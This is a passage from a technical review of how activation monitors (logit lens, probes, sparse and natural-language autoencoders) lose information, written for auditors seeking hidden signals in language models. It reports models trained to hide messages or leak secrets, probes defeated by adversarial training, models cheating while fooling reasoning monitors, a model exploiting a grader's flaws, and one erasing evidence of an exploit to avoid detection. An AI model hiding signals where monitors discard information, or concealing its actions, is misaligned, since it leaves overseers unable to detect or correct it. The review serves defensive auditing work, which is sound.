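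Later work has mostly supported the experiment but disputed what it means. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), even the initial sceptics replicated and extended the results. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that non-robust features were of little use to networks that learn from unlabelled images, for instance by filling in missing parts. They regard the features as shortcuts tied to one way of training. That is a reason for caution in applying the experiment to language models, which learn mostly from unlabelled text. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that adversarial changes to images have some effect on human judgments too.

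A newer explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than an activation has dimensions, so their directions overlap and each feature slightly disturbs the others. An attacker can add up many of these small disturbances to change the network's output. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that represent 100 features with 20 numbers. More superposition made the networks easier to attack, and training them on attacks reduced superposition. In a real image classifier they could test only the second effect, and the evidence was indirect. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations better when the classifier had been trained to resist attacks.

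Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same kind of small network with 30 strong features and 70 faint ones, each a thirtieth as large as a strong one. Normal training kept all 100 in the two settings where features were rarest. Training on attacks dropped exactly the 70 faint features in every setting. This loss is partly built into the experiment, because the attacks could shift an input by several times the size of a faint feature. Still, normal training keeps faint information when it is useful and nothing disrupts it, so an auditor who finds small-amplitude signals needn't suspect that training penalized openness.

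### A second message in a language model

*Steganography via internal activations is already possible in small language models*, a 2025 Alignment Forum post, reports an attempt to train a language model to carry a concealed message. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had to write up to seven sentences on a topic such as 3D modelling while solving a pair of simultaneous equations that it wasn't allowed to mention, and then state the value of x. A small additional network, which the researchers call a translator, had to predict a worked solution to the equations from the model's final-layer activations over the sentences on the topic.

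They trained the model and the translator together, with separate losses for the public sentences, the worked solution and the final answer. The training therefore met all three conditions: it rewarded the model for keeping the solution, penalized it for letting the solution disturb the public text, and trained the model jointly with the translator.

The translator recovered a mostly correct, step-by-step solution from activations that also produced ordinary sentences. The best version reached a loss of 0.26 on the solution's tokens, so it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 77 per cent, assuming the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual. Every version made at least one arithmetic mistake. The researchers say none of the translators could have solved the equations without the model.

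To find out when the model did the calculation, the researchers copied activations from the original model into the retrained one at chosen positions, a method known as *activation patching*. When they replaced the activations over the equations but not at the line break that followed, the solution kept its form but its numbers got worse. When they replaced only those at the line break, the solution turned into gibberish. The model had therefore done the main calculation before writing its first public sentence, and the researchers found no hidden reasoning over the answer tokens. Some mistakes in the recovered solutions fit this account. A solution might contain "48 / 6 = −2", for example, where −2 was the correct value of x and the model had apparently just copied it into place.

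One experiment penalised changes to the activations over the equations to try to push the calculation into the public sentences. The loss on the solution rose to about 0.61, the model often stopped producing sensible text, and patching gave the same result as before.

The experiment is good evidence that activations can carry a second message when training rewards one. It is much weaker evidence about hidden reasoning, because only the translator read the message, and the researchers acknowledge that the model may be unable to use it. The solution was also hidden only from someone reading the text. Training did not penalise messages that a probe could read, so it created no pressure to make the signal faint.

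### Models that reason in activations

Some newer models use their own activations as notes. Most reasoning models write out intermediate steps as text, but a *latent reasoning model* feeds its final-layer activation back in as the next input without turning it into a word. Coconut, a well-known example, starts from a model that writes its steps and replaces them one at a time with activations during training. CODI trains a version with written steps alongside a version without them, and transfers what the first learns to the second. In both, training for correct answers encourages the network to keep useful information in activations that it both writes and reads, but nothing penalises making those activations readable.

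If the penalty matters, these models should be fairly easy to read, and so far they are. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained small models of both kinds and converted each latent step into the words it most resembled. On arithmetic problems that the models answered correctly, they found a complete expected solution 65 to 93 per cent of the time, compared with 2 to 8 per cent for solutions taken from other problems. However, the search could use starting numbers from the question. Without them, the rate for three of the four models fell to between 8 and 17 per cent. Those models mostly stored intermediate results, not whole equations.

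Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that the training used written solutions, which may be why the activations resemble them. A model that learned latent reasoning from scratch might be much harder to read.

Finding a readable step also doesn't show that the model uses it. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found similar readable patterns in comparison models that didn't feed activations back. When they removed Coconut's latent steps, its accuracy fell from 35.7 to 7.7 per cent on arithmetic, but only from 98.0 to 97.8 per cent on a task about following links in a graph. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) concludes that Coconut's latent steps serve mainly as placeholders, which seems right for some tasks but not for arithmetic.

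Aswal and colleagues also looked for the part of each activation that most affected the answer, and often found that it was a small set of directions. Removing those directions reduced accuracy on arithmetic, while removing the same number of random directions did almost nothing. Because they chose the directions by effect rather than size, this doesn't show whether the influential part is faint. It does mean that a tool could reproduce most of an activation and still lose the part that most affects the answer.

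Training can also push towards readability. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes SIM-CoT, a method that adds a decoder during training to match each latent step to a written one. This is intended to stop the latent steps from collapsing into near-copies of each other, so making the steps more readable is also meant to train the model better.

### The case against expecting a code

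Ordinary pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token of a text. This favors keeping information that improves predictions, and the layers that write to the residual stream train together with the layers that read it. But pretraining doesn't include a monitor, so it doesn't penalize a signal for being easy to detect.

When a model relies on some information, training also tends to favor a stronger signal for it. In the running example, doubling the faint signal from 0.01 to 0.02 would raise its capacity from about 8,900 bits to about 12,900. Competition with other information in the same activation may keep some signals small, but that isn't pressure to hide them. Low-order bits are an even less likely place for a code, because the gradients that guide training mostly don't reflect the effects of rounding. The norm is a more plausible place, since small recurrent networks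 can learn to store information in magnitude when a task rewards it.

Recent studies of hidden computation are consistent with this. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) gave two large models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, meaningless filler such as a row of dots between a question and its answer. DeepSeek's accuracy on systems of equations rose from 31 to 61 per cent, although nobody had trained it to use filler. The calculation did not appear in the text, but a method that needed no training or correct answers recovered the intermediate values from the activations over the dots 82 to 94 per cent of the time.

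They also copied the activations stored at the filler tokens from one problem into another. This moved the first problem's answer from about 236th to 15th place in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, so the model was using what it had stored there. The models stored and retrieved this information without leaving any sign of it in the text, but an activation monitor could easily read it.

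Attempts to strengthen such computation have had limited success. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models and found gains from filler of up to 13 percentage points. With filler, Claude Opus 4.5 could also satisfy a secret arithmetic rule without losing accuracy on its main task. But training Qwen3-235B to make better use of filler, whether by reinforcement learning or on examples, produced no benefit that lasted into testing. Probes on Qwen's filler activations could predict the correct answer, so here too a monitor of activations would have had information to detect.

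Even a simple code in text seems to need deliberate training. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) trained a model to reason in ROT-13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, because none of the open models it tested could do so coherently when prompted.

No published study appears to show a deployed language model hiding information in its norms, faint components or low-order bits without someone training it to. But a faint code could have gone unnoticed, because most studies use tools that convert activations into likely words or predict known answers, and those tools detect strong, familiar signals.

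The argument from ordinary pretraining also stops applying once a developer trains a model against a monitor. As Brauer and colleagues recount, Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that training models hard against a monitor of their written reasoning could produce models that still cheated but wrote reasoning the monitor accepted. A developer who penalised a model for what a probe detected in its activations, while still rewarding the underlying behaviour, would recreate all the conditions that produced CycleGAN's code. An auditor should therefore ask whether any monitor's output has influenced the training, including through filtering training data or choosing between versions of a model.

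## Finding what each monitoring tool discards

Every monitor discards part of the activation. Software discards some information before the monitor reads the activation, by selecting a layer, saving the numbers in a particular format or rescaling them. The monitor discards more when it reduces thousands of numbers to a score, a list of words or a paragraph of English.

### The logit lens

The *logit lens* is the cheapest way to turn an activation into words. A language model ends by normalising its last activation and multiplying it by a matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The lens applies the same two steps to an activation from an earlier layer. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* writes this as

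LL_k(h) = top_k (W_U · norm(h))

where h is the activation, W_U is the matrix and top_k keeps the k tokens with the highest scores, commonly 30.

The normalisation removes the norm, so the activations (3, 4) and (6, 8) produce the same list. Keeping only the top 30 tokens removes most of the remaining information. In the running example, an activation with a norm of 64 contains a signal with a norm of 0.64. If the signal points exactly along one token's row of the matrix, the best case for detection, and the rest of the activation is unrelated to that row, the signal raises the token's score by about 0.64 standard deviations. In a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens with bell-shaped scores, a token has to be about 3.5 standard deviations above average to reach the top 30, so a signal this faint would hardly ever put a new token on the list. An auditor who kept all the scores and averaged them over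 many activations could recover some of what the cut removes.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is used to find the concepts a model uses partway through a calculation. It averages many measurements of how small changes at one layer affect what comes later, but some of these measurements are very noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar activations, drops most of the groups that give poor results and filters out spurious tokens. It found intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens did. However, the discarded groups and tokens could include evidence of an unusual signal that someone is looking for.

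### Probes and usable information

A *linear probe* multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. It keeps information about the norm unless the person training it rescales the activations first, which is common. But it can't measure the norm on its own, because the norm depends on the squares of the numbers.

Linear probes can detect even faint signals. Suppose the signal in the running example is one fixed pattern that the model adds for "yes" and subtracts for "no". A probe whose weights match the pattern gets +0.64 or −0.64 from the signal, plus a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 from the rest of the activation. It would be right about 74 per cent of the time from a single activation. Averaging 16 unrelated activations that carry the same answer would raise this above 99 per cent.

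Finding the weights is harder. An auditor could compare the average "yes" activation with the average "no" activation, but even with 5,000 labelled examples of each, the random error would be as large as the pattern. The probe would be right only about 67 per cent of the time. This estimate assumes that all 4,096 numbers vary independently. Real activations vary much less in some directions than in others, and a signal in a direction with little variation would be easier to find. Many probes also use *ridge regression*, which penalises large weights to avoid fitting noise. A faint signal needs large weights to affect the result, so the penalty can suppress it.

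More data doesn't always help. In the even-and-odd scheme described earlier, a number moves up about as often as it moves down, whichever bit it carries. No weighted sum can separate the 0s from the 1s, although a reader who knows the rule recovers every bit. *Usable information* is the part of the information that a given class of probes can extract. For a class V, it is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

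where Y is the fact and X is the activation. H_V(Y) is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains for the best predictor in the class when it doesn't receive the activation, and H_V(Y | X) is what remains when it does. An evenly balanced bit starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. In the even-and-odd scheme, linear probes leave all of it, so the usable information is zero. A class that includes the even-and-odd rule leaves none, so the usable information is 1 bit.

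The usual non-linear probe is a small neural network. It could represent the even-and-odd rule, but ordinary training might well not find it, because the answer flips about 50 times as a number goes from 1 to 2.

Processing cannot increase information in Shannon's sense, but it can increase usable information. If a later layer decodes a scrambled fact, a linear probe may be able to read the fact there even though it could not at earlier layers. Finding nothing with a probe at one layer is therefore only weak evidence that a probe would find nothing at the next.

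### Probes on models that leak secrets

Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, tested probes on models they had fine-tuned to leak secrets through ordinary-looking text. Each prompt contained a four-letter secret, which the model encoded as 32 bits through the choice of words in its reply. Although this code didn't use scale or precision, it is relevant to activation monitors because the model had to represent the secret internally to choose the words.

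The researchers trained linear probes to recover the secret from the activations at four layers of both the fine-tuned and the original models. They needed the comparison because the secret is in the prompt, so any model's activations will reflect it to some extent. The probes read the secret up to 33 per cent more accurately in the fine-tuned models. When the probes could use knowledge of the code, they typically predicted 95 to 100 per cent of the bits correctly at the final layer, compared with about 60 per cent in the original models. At the middle layers, accuracy generally differed little between the two, so an auditor who had looked only there could have missed the leak.

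In another test, the researchers scrambled the code so that nobody could decode the secret from the text. The secret was still easier to recover from the activations than from those of the original models, except in one model in which the researchers had retrained all the weights.

Westphal, Douglas and colleagues repeated the experiment on five models in *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) and added a small neural network as a second, non-linear probe. They counted a model as detected only if the secret was more readable than in the original model at every layer they tracked. At least one probe detected each model, but the linear probe missed one of the Qwen models and the non-linear probe missed the Llama model. Adversarial training then defeated both probes on all five models, which continued to leak the secret.

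A different set of test prompts restored detection. The earlier prompts had varied freely in wording, while the new ones all followed the template "Can you help me [DO] my [THING]?" and differed only in the task. As the share of these prompts rose, the secret became easier to read, and eventually both probes detected all five models. According to the researchers, incidental variation in the earlier wording had made the secret too hard for the probes to separate out. The models were leaking the secret in both tests, so the choice of prompts had changed how much of the information the probes could use.

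The researchers note that, in theory, a transformer's activations determine its entire input. It is therefore more useful for an auditor to ask which probes can read a fact from the prompt, and on what data, than to ask whether the fact is "present". In these experiments, the researchers also knew the secrets and could use them as labels to train the probes. An auditor may not have this advantage, because they may not know what a model is leaking.

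### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation h as

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a fixed vector, each d is a direction from the learned dictionary and each f is that direction's strength. For any one activation, almost all the strengths are zero.

Developers scale activations differently before these tools process them. OpenAI's 2024 autoencoders for GPT-4 rescale every activation to length one, which removes the norm at the start. Anthropic's 2024 autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet multiply every activation by the same constant, so longer activations still produce larger strengths. People who look only at which directions are active, and at their labels, still lose this information about the norm.

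Sparse autoencoders tend to lose faint components. Suppose the activation in the running example consists of 100 perpendicular directions, each with a strength of 6.4, which gives a norm of 64. The signal is a tenth as strong as each of them. An autoencoder that keeps only the 100 strongest directions will drop it, and one that penalises the sum of the strengths will tend to shrink it to zero.

The dictionary may also lack the right direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used several tools to audit a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had directions for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them, which was that they exploited the grader's flaws.

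One way to measure what an autoencoder discards is to replace a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and see how much worse the model predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at a single layer usually left a model predicting text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Newer autoencoders may do better, but the estimate suggests that the discarded part of an activation contains much that the model uses, along with any noise.

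### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder has to fit an activation into a few paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build its two halves from copies of the model under study. The *activation verbaliser* receives a fixed prompt with the activation in place of one token, and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The *activation reconstructor* processes this explanation, stopping at the layer the original activation came from. A learned linear step then converts the reconstructor's last activation into an estimate of the original.

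Unmodified copies produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both halves on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had to guess what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of a piece of text. They then trained the two together to minimise

L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the explanation, AR(z) is the reconstruction and E is the average over many activations. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error, and a penalty keeps its writing close to the style of the summaries.

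The researchers rescale every activation to a norm of one to keep training stable, after a few activations with unusually large norms produced very large errors in earlier experiments on the open model Gemma-3-27B. The verbaliser then receives each rescaled activation multiplied by a fixed constant, so the original norm can affect the explanation only if the direction varies with it. Activation oracles also lose the norm, because they divide each activation by it before adding the result to their own internal state.

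The squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* therefore describes the training as minimising 1 − cos θ, which ignores the length of the reconstruction too.

The usual score is the *fraction of variance explained*:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A tool that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage of training and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end. The score rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the amount of training.

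### What a score of 0.7 leaves out

If the activations in the running example average out to zero, the signal accounts for about 0.01 per cent of their variance. A tool with a score of 0.7 leaves 30 per cent unexplained:

0.30 / 0.0001 = 3,000

The unexplained part therefore has 3,000 times as much variance as the signal. At a score of 0.6 the ratio is 4,000, and at 0.8 it is 2,000. The score would have to reach 0.9999 for the two variances to be equal.

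Even with a large unexplained part, the tool might reproduce the signal perfectly and miss other things. But adding a perfect copy of the signal would raise the score only from 0.7 to 0.7001, so training gives the verbaliser almost no reward for mentioning the signal.

The explanation's length also limits how much of the signal it can describe. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, each token can carry at most log₂ 150,000 ≈ 17.2 bits, so 500 tokens can carry at most about 8,600 bits. Fluent English carries far less, because many words are predictable from their context. The signal could hold up to about 8,900 bits, so a 500-token explanation could not describe every possible message in full. A one-bit message would fit easily, but the verbaliser would still have little incentive to include it.

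Subtracting one model's activations from another's can make a faint signal much easier to read. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* tested models that had been retrained to conceal a secret word. Giving the verbaliser the differences between their activations and the original model's revealed the word in most of the models. The secret words weren't necessarily faint signals, but subtraction should help with those too. If two versions of a model differed only by the signal in the running example, subtraction would leave the signal's changes of 0.01 per number and rounding errors of about 0.003. After rescaling to length one, the signal would be the largest part of the difference.

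A real difference also contains every other effect of retraining. Rescaling makes a negligible difference look as strong as a large one, so an auditor should record the size of each difference before rescaling it.

### Good scores with false explanations

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. In an experiment on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, researchers started one autoencoder from ordinary summaries and another from summaries in which Claude had deliberately made false statements about the text. After training, the first scored 0.70 and the second 0.68, even though 99.3 per cent of the second one's claims were implausible. Only 7.6 per cent of the first one's claims were plausible, down from 21 per cent before reinforcement learning.

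About 64 per cent of one version's claims about the theme of a text were plausible, but only 24 per cent of its claims about specific details were. It scored 0.61, while another version, started from descriptions of the last token alone, scored 0.67. Both versions usually quoted the last token of the text correctly, which may account for much of their scores. The experiment used a small model and limited training data, and Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 was considerably more accurate.

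The two halves could also develop a private code, in which the explanation carries information that an English reader wouldn't recognise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the researchers found little evidence of a code. The risk is still real, because in some early runs without the summaries, the explanations became garbled while their scores rose.

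Another check is to reverse a single claim in the explanation and measure how much worse the reconstruction becomes. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses this test but notes that a reconstruction can depend on the wording of a false claim.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee true explanations. If the verbaliser consistently swapped the meanings of words and the reconstructor reversed the swap, every score would stay the same, but the text would mislead a human reader. The paper therefore tests whether a reader can pick out a true account of a conversation from close but false alternatives. On a scale where 0 is the result with shuffled evidence and 100 is perfect, a language model that read the explanations scored 12 for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25 for Gemma-3-12B. When it read the conversations themselves, it scored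 between 92 and 100.

A second test in the same paper examined whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which the conversation didn't reveal. A linear probe found this information in the activations. The explanations never mentioned the hint, and a monitor that read them recovered little of the information. The logit lens and an activation oracle also did worse than the probe. This is direct evidence that a simple probe can read information that all three text-producing tools largely miss.

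Some information may be hard for a model to express in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a *backdoor*, a planted behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The model may be unable to name the trigger even when other tools can detect it in the activations. But they note that their method may detect information that linear tools miss because it isn't stored along a simple direction.

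### Layers, positions and longer training

An autoencoder trained at one layer can miss information that is clear at another layer. In the audit of the grader-exploiting model, the output of autoencoders trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned the grader's flaws. The output of those trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual habits, but not the flaws behind them.

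In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found something similar in versions of Qwen3-8B that kept a secret word. For six of the words, an autoencoder trained on layer 24 revealed the word more often when given an activation from an earlier layer instead. Giving the verbaliser activations from 28 layers at once also helped.

They also found that longer training could make the explanations less useful. The explanations at first got better at naming a method the model might have used to solve a maths problem and at indicating when a book was written, but later got worse at both while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace details that help reconstruction little with details that help it more. A faint signal would be an extreme example of a detail that helps little.

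More information is lost when a tool takes too much compute to run on every token. Explaining each activation takes about 500 tokens, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a text longer than about ten thousand tokens. To check whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested, they sampled 50 tokens from each response. In one scenario, the tool detected this recognition less often than the model stated it openly, apparently because the sampled tokens mostly fell outside the relevant passage.

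Bazzani and Mossing averaged up to 256 neighbouring activations and explained the average. Averaging weakens a signal that appears at one position but strengthens one that persists. If the signal in the running example stayed the same across 16 otherwise unrelated activations, averaging them would raise its size from 1 to about 4 per cent of the whole. In their tests, wider averages made secret words harder to recover. Signs in the activations that the model had made something up became easier to find until the window grew longer than the invented passage.

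Despite these weaknesses, developers already rely on such tools, which Bazzani and Mossing describe as common in audits before a model's release. In one investigation, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview removed evidence of an exploit it had written, and the explanations described this as an attempt to avoid detection. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team now works partly on monitoring misalignment that models don't put into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly.

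### A checklist for any monitor

1. Which layers and token positions does the monitor read? A clean result applies only to those.
2. In what format does the software save the activations? If the model uses 16-bit numbers and the saved copy has 8, many of the low-order bits are already gone.
3. Does doubling the size of an activation change the output? If it doesn't, the auditor should record the norm separately, which takes only one number per activation.
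4. How faint can a known signal be before the monitor stops responding to it? An auditor can add a test pattern at 1 per cent of the norm and increase it until the output changes.
5. How much does the model's performance fall when the tool's reconstruction replaces the original activation? If the fall is large, the auditor should run probes on the unexplained part as well.
6. What kinds of pattern can the monitor recognise? It helps to use both linear and non-linear probes, to compare the results with those for an unmodified model, and to test both varied prompts and prompts that follow a fixed template.
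7. If the output is text, what other evidence supports the claims that matter? A good reconstruction score isn't enough.
8. Did the monitor influence the model's training? If so, the auditor needs a second monitor that played no part in it.

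## Testing whether the model stores information in magnitude

Later layers can depend on the norm even though normalisation layers divide it out. Each layer reads a rescaled copy of the residual stream but adds its output to the stream itself.

The activations (10, 0) and (20, 0) have the same direction, so they are identical after rescaling, and the next layer computes the same output for both, say (0, 1). Adding that output gives (10, 1) and (20, 1). The same addition turns a long vector less than a short one. The first activation therefore turns by 5.7 degrees and the second by only 2.9, so the layer after that receives two different directions.

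In the running example, the norm is either 64 or 128. If a later layer adds an output with a norm of 6.4 at a right angle, the activation's direction turns by about 5.7 degrees in the first case and 2.9 degrees in the second. The bit stored in the norm now also affects the direction, so a monitor that rescales activations may be able to read it after this layer, even if it missed it one layer earlier.

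A large norm can also be useful without encoding a message. During training, gradients shrink as they pass back through a normalisation layer, and they shrink more when the activation is larger. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, checked this by removing the largest components of an activation one at a time. The gradient multiplied by the activation's overall size stayed nearly constant, between 0.89 and 0.95. An auditor who finds an unusual norm should consider this explanation before suspecting a code.

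### Tokens stored at different scales

The best-documented magnitude code comes from small recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and stores what it retains from earlier tokens in a list of numbers called its state. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30, then repeat the sequence after a marker. The state after the last token therefore had to hold the whole sequence. Networks with 48 numbers in the state repeated 95 per cent of sequences perfectly, those with 64 repeated 97 per cent, and larger ones made almost no mistakes.

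The researchers tested three hypotheses about how the networks stored the tokens in a sequence. The first was that each position in the sequence had its own set of directions. If so, copying the values along those directions from another sequence's state should change only the token at that position. The second was that the networks stored pairs of neighbouring tokens in the same way.

The third hypothesis came from inspecting the networks' gates, which control how much of each new token enters the state. In a large network, different gates shut sharply at different positions. In a small one, they all closed gradually together, so each token entered at a smaller scale than the one before. The researchers call the result an "onion representation", and they built a toy version in which each token is 0.4 times the size of the previous one:

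state = 1 × a + 0.4 × b + 0.16 × c

Here a, b and c are the vectors for the first three tokens. The network outputs the token for a first because a is the largest. It then receives that token as its next input and subtracts a from the state, which leaves b as the largest. The scheme works because the later tokens (0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 and so on) add up to less than 0.67, so they can't outweigh the first.

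To test this hypothesis in the trained networks, the researchers learned a vector for each token and a scale for each position. They replaced a token by adding the difference between the new and old tokens' vectors, multiplied by that position's scale. The table shows the share of interventions that produced the intended sequence.

| Assumption behind the intervention | Size 48 | Size 64 | Size 256 | Size 1,024 |
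|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each position has its own directions | 0% | 0% | 18% | 100% |
| Each pair of neighbours has its own directions | 1% | 1% | 97% | 100% |
| Each position has its own scale | 83% | 87% | 91% | 94% |

When the researchers fixed the terms that make the scale depend on position, instead of learning them, accuracy fell to 21 per cent.

No single direction shows whether a token is in a particular position in this code, because a token has the same direction wherever it occurs. Suppose an auditor tests whether the second token is *a* by measuring how much of *a*'s direction the toy state contains. If the second token is *a*, the result is 0.4, 0.56, 1.4 or 1.56, depending on whether *a* also occurs first or third. If it isn't, the result is 0, 0.16, 1 or 1.16. No cut-off separates the two groups, since 1 lies between 0.56 and 1.4. The auditor has to identify and remove the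 first token before reading the second.

Ordinary probes failed for this reason. At size 64, a linear probe recovered 1 per cent of sequences, and a small neural network recovered 4 per cent. A probe designed to remove one token at a time recovered 97 per cent.

Whether networks learned the onion code also depended on whether they received their own outputs while repeating the sequence. Csordás and colleagues trained other networks without this feedback, and these didn't learn the code. At size 64, they used directions instead and still solved the task perfectly. Lack of space seems to have mattered too, because giving each combination of token and position its own direction would take nearly 300 directions, while the onion code needs only 30, one for each token.

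"Magnitude" here means the size of each component, not the norm of the whole state. Dividing the toy state by its norm would leave the ratios 1 : 0.4 : 0.16 unchanged, so the code would still be readable. An auditor therefore needs separate tests for information in the norm and in the relative sizes of the components.

### Neurons that change confidence through the norm

The second case does involve the norm. It depends on the output matrix, which turns the final normalised activation into token scores. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that about a dozen of the activation's 768 dimensions in GPT-2 Small barely affect the matrix's output. Yet a few neurons in the last layer write almost entirely into those dimensions, with unusually large weights. Training penalises large weights, so these neurons probably do something useful.

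Suppose, for example, that an activation is (3, 4, 0), and the output matrix gives one token a score of ten times the first normalised number, gives another a score of ten times the second, and ignores the third. The norm is 5, so the scores are 6 and 8, and the second token gets a probability of 88 per cent. If a neuron adds 12 to the third number, the norm becomes 13, the scores shrink to 2.3 and 3.1, and the second token's probability falls to 68 per cent. That token is still the most likely, but the model is less confident in it.

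To test whether the real neurons work this way, the researchers set each neuron to its average value and measured the change in the model's loss. They did this once with the scale of the final normalisation free to change and once with it held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results were about the same. For six of the suspected neurons, the change in loss was much smaller with the scale fixed, which means that much of their effect depended on the norm.

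They found such neurons in several families of models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. In one experiment, they gave GPT-2 Small the same 100 tokens twice in a row. The model became very confident during the repetition, but one of the neurons limited that confidence. When the researchers capped this neuron's activation at its average from the first pass, the entropy of the predictions, a measure of uncertainty, fell by up to 70 per cent.

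Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, checked the explanation by removing normalisation from GPT-2. They replaced each varying divisor with a fixed number, one normalisation layer at a time, and retrained the model briefly after each change. The loss rose only slightly. In GPT-2 Medium, setting the three strongest confidence neurons to their average values affected the original model but not the one without normalisation. The altered model was also more confident, with an average entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86 for the original.

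This check is weaker evidence of what the neurons do in the original model than the test with the scale held fixed. Retraining alone, with normalisation left in place, also reduced the neurons' effect considerably. And with a fixed divisor, a neuron that writes where the output matrix barely reads cannot change the scores, so the effect had to disappear if the explanation was right. The result does rule out another route from the neurons to the output.

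Some monitoring methods would miss these neurons, including *direct logit attribution*, which treats the normalisation scale as constant when estimating how much each part of a model contributes to the scores. Baroni and colleagues found that its estimates for GPT-2 Small's attention heads were off by about half the true effect on average. The information isn't really secret, though, because anyone with the model's output probabilities can measure its confidence directly.

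### Swapping norms between inputs

An auditor can test whether the norm carries information by swapping it between two inputs. The first step is to record both activations at the same layer and position. Each activation then keeps its own direction but takes the other's norm:

new activation A = (norm of B / norm of A) × A

Swapping the norms of A = (3, 4), with norm 5, and B = (12, 5), with norm 13, while keeping their directions gives (7.8, 10.4) and (4.6, 1.9). The auditor lets the model continue from the new activations and compares its answers with the original ones. Swaps between inputs that have the same answer serve as a control.

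If the answer for A moves towards the answer for B, and the control swaps have no such effect, then the norm carried information about the answer. If the output merely gets worse, the model may work properly only when the norm is roughly the right size, since a wrong norm makes later layers change the activation's direction too much or too little. If nothing changes, the norm may be unimportant, but an earlier layer may also have copied its information into the direction, or the model may have spread it over several positions. Repeating the swap at several layers and at many positions at once can help check for these last two possibilities.

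The closest published experiment changed norms without swapping them. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) compared the effects of changing an activation's norm with those of changing its direction, moving the activation the same distance in both cases. Without this matching, a larger effect might only reflect a larger change. For an activation with a norm of 64, a move of 6.4 means scaling it by 0.9 or 1.1, or turning it by about 5.7 degrees.

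In the language model Pythia-410M, where the internal states mostly have norms between 15 and 25, moving the states by a distance of 1 raised the loss by 0.368 when the move changed their direction and by 0.009 when it changed their norm. But in a test of subject–verb agreement, changing the norm did more harm. Moves of 5 lowered accuracy from 89.5 to 69.1 per cent when they changed the norm, and to 87.9 per cent when they changed the direction.

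The second result suggests that the model's handling of grammar depends on the norm, but it doesn't show that the norm stores grammatical information. The researchers randomly lengthened or shortened activations at every position in eight consecutive layers, which could disrupt a calculation that merely relies on activations being their normal size. The two kinds of change also didn't stay matched in size, and by the final layer a change of direction was about three times as large as a change of norm.

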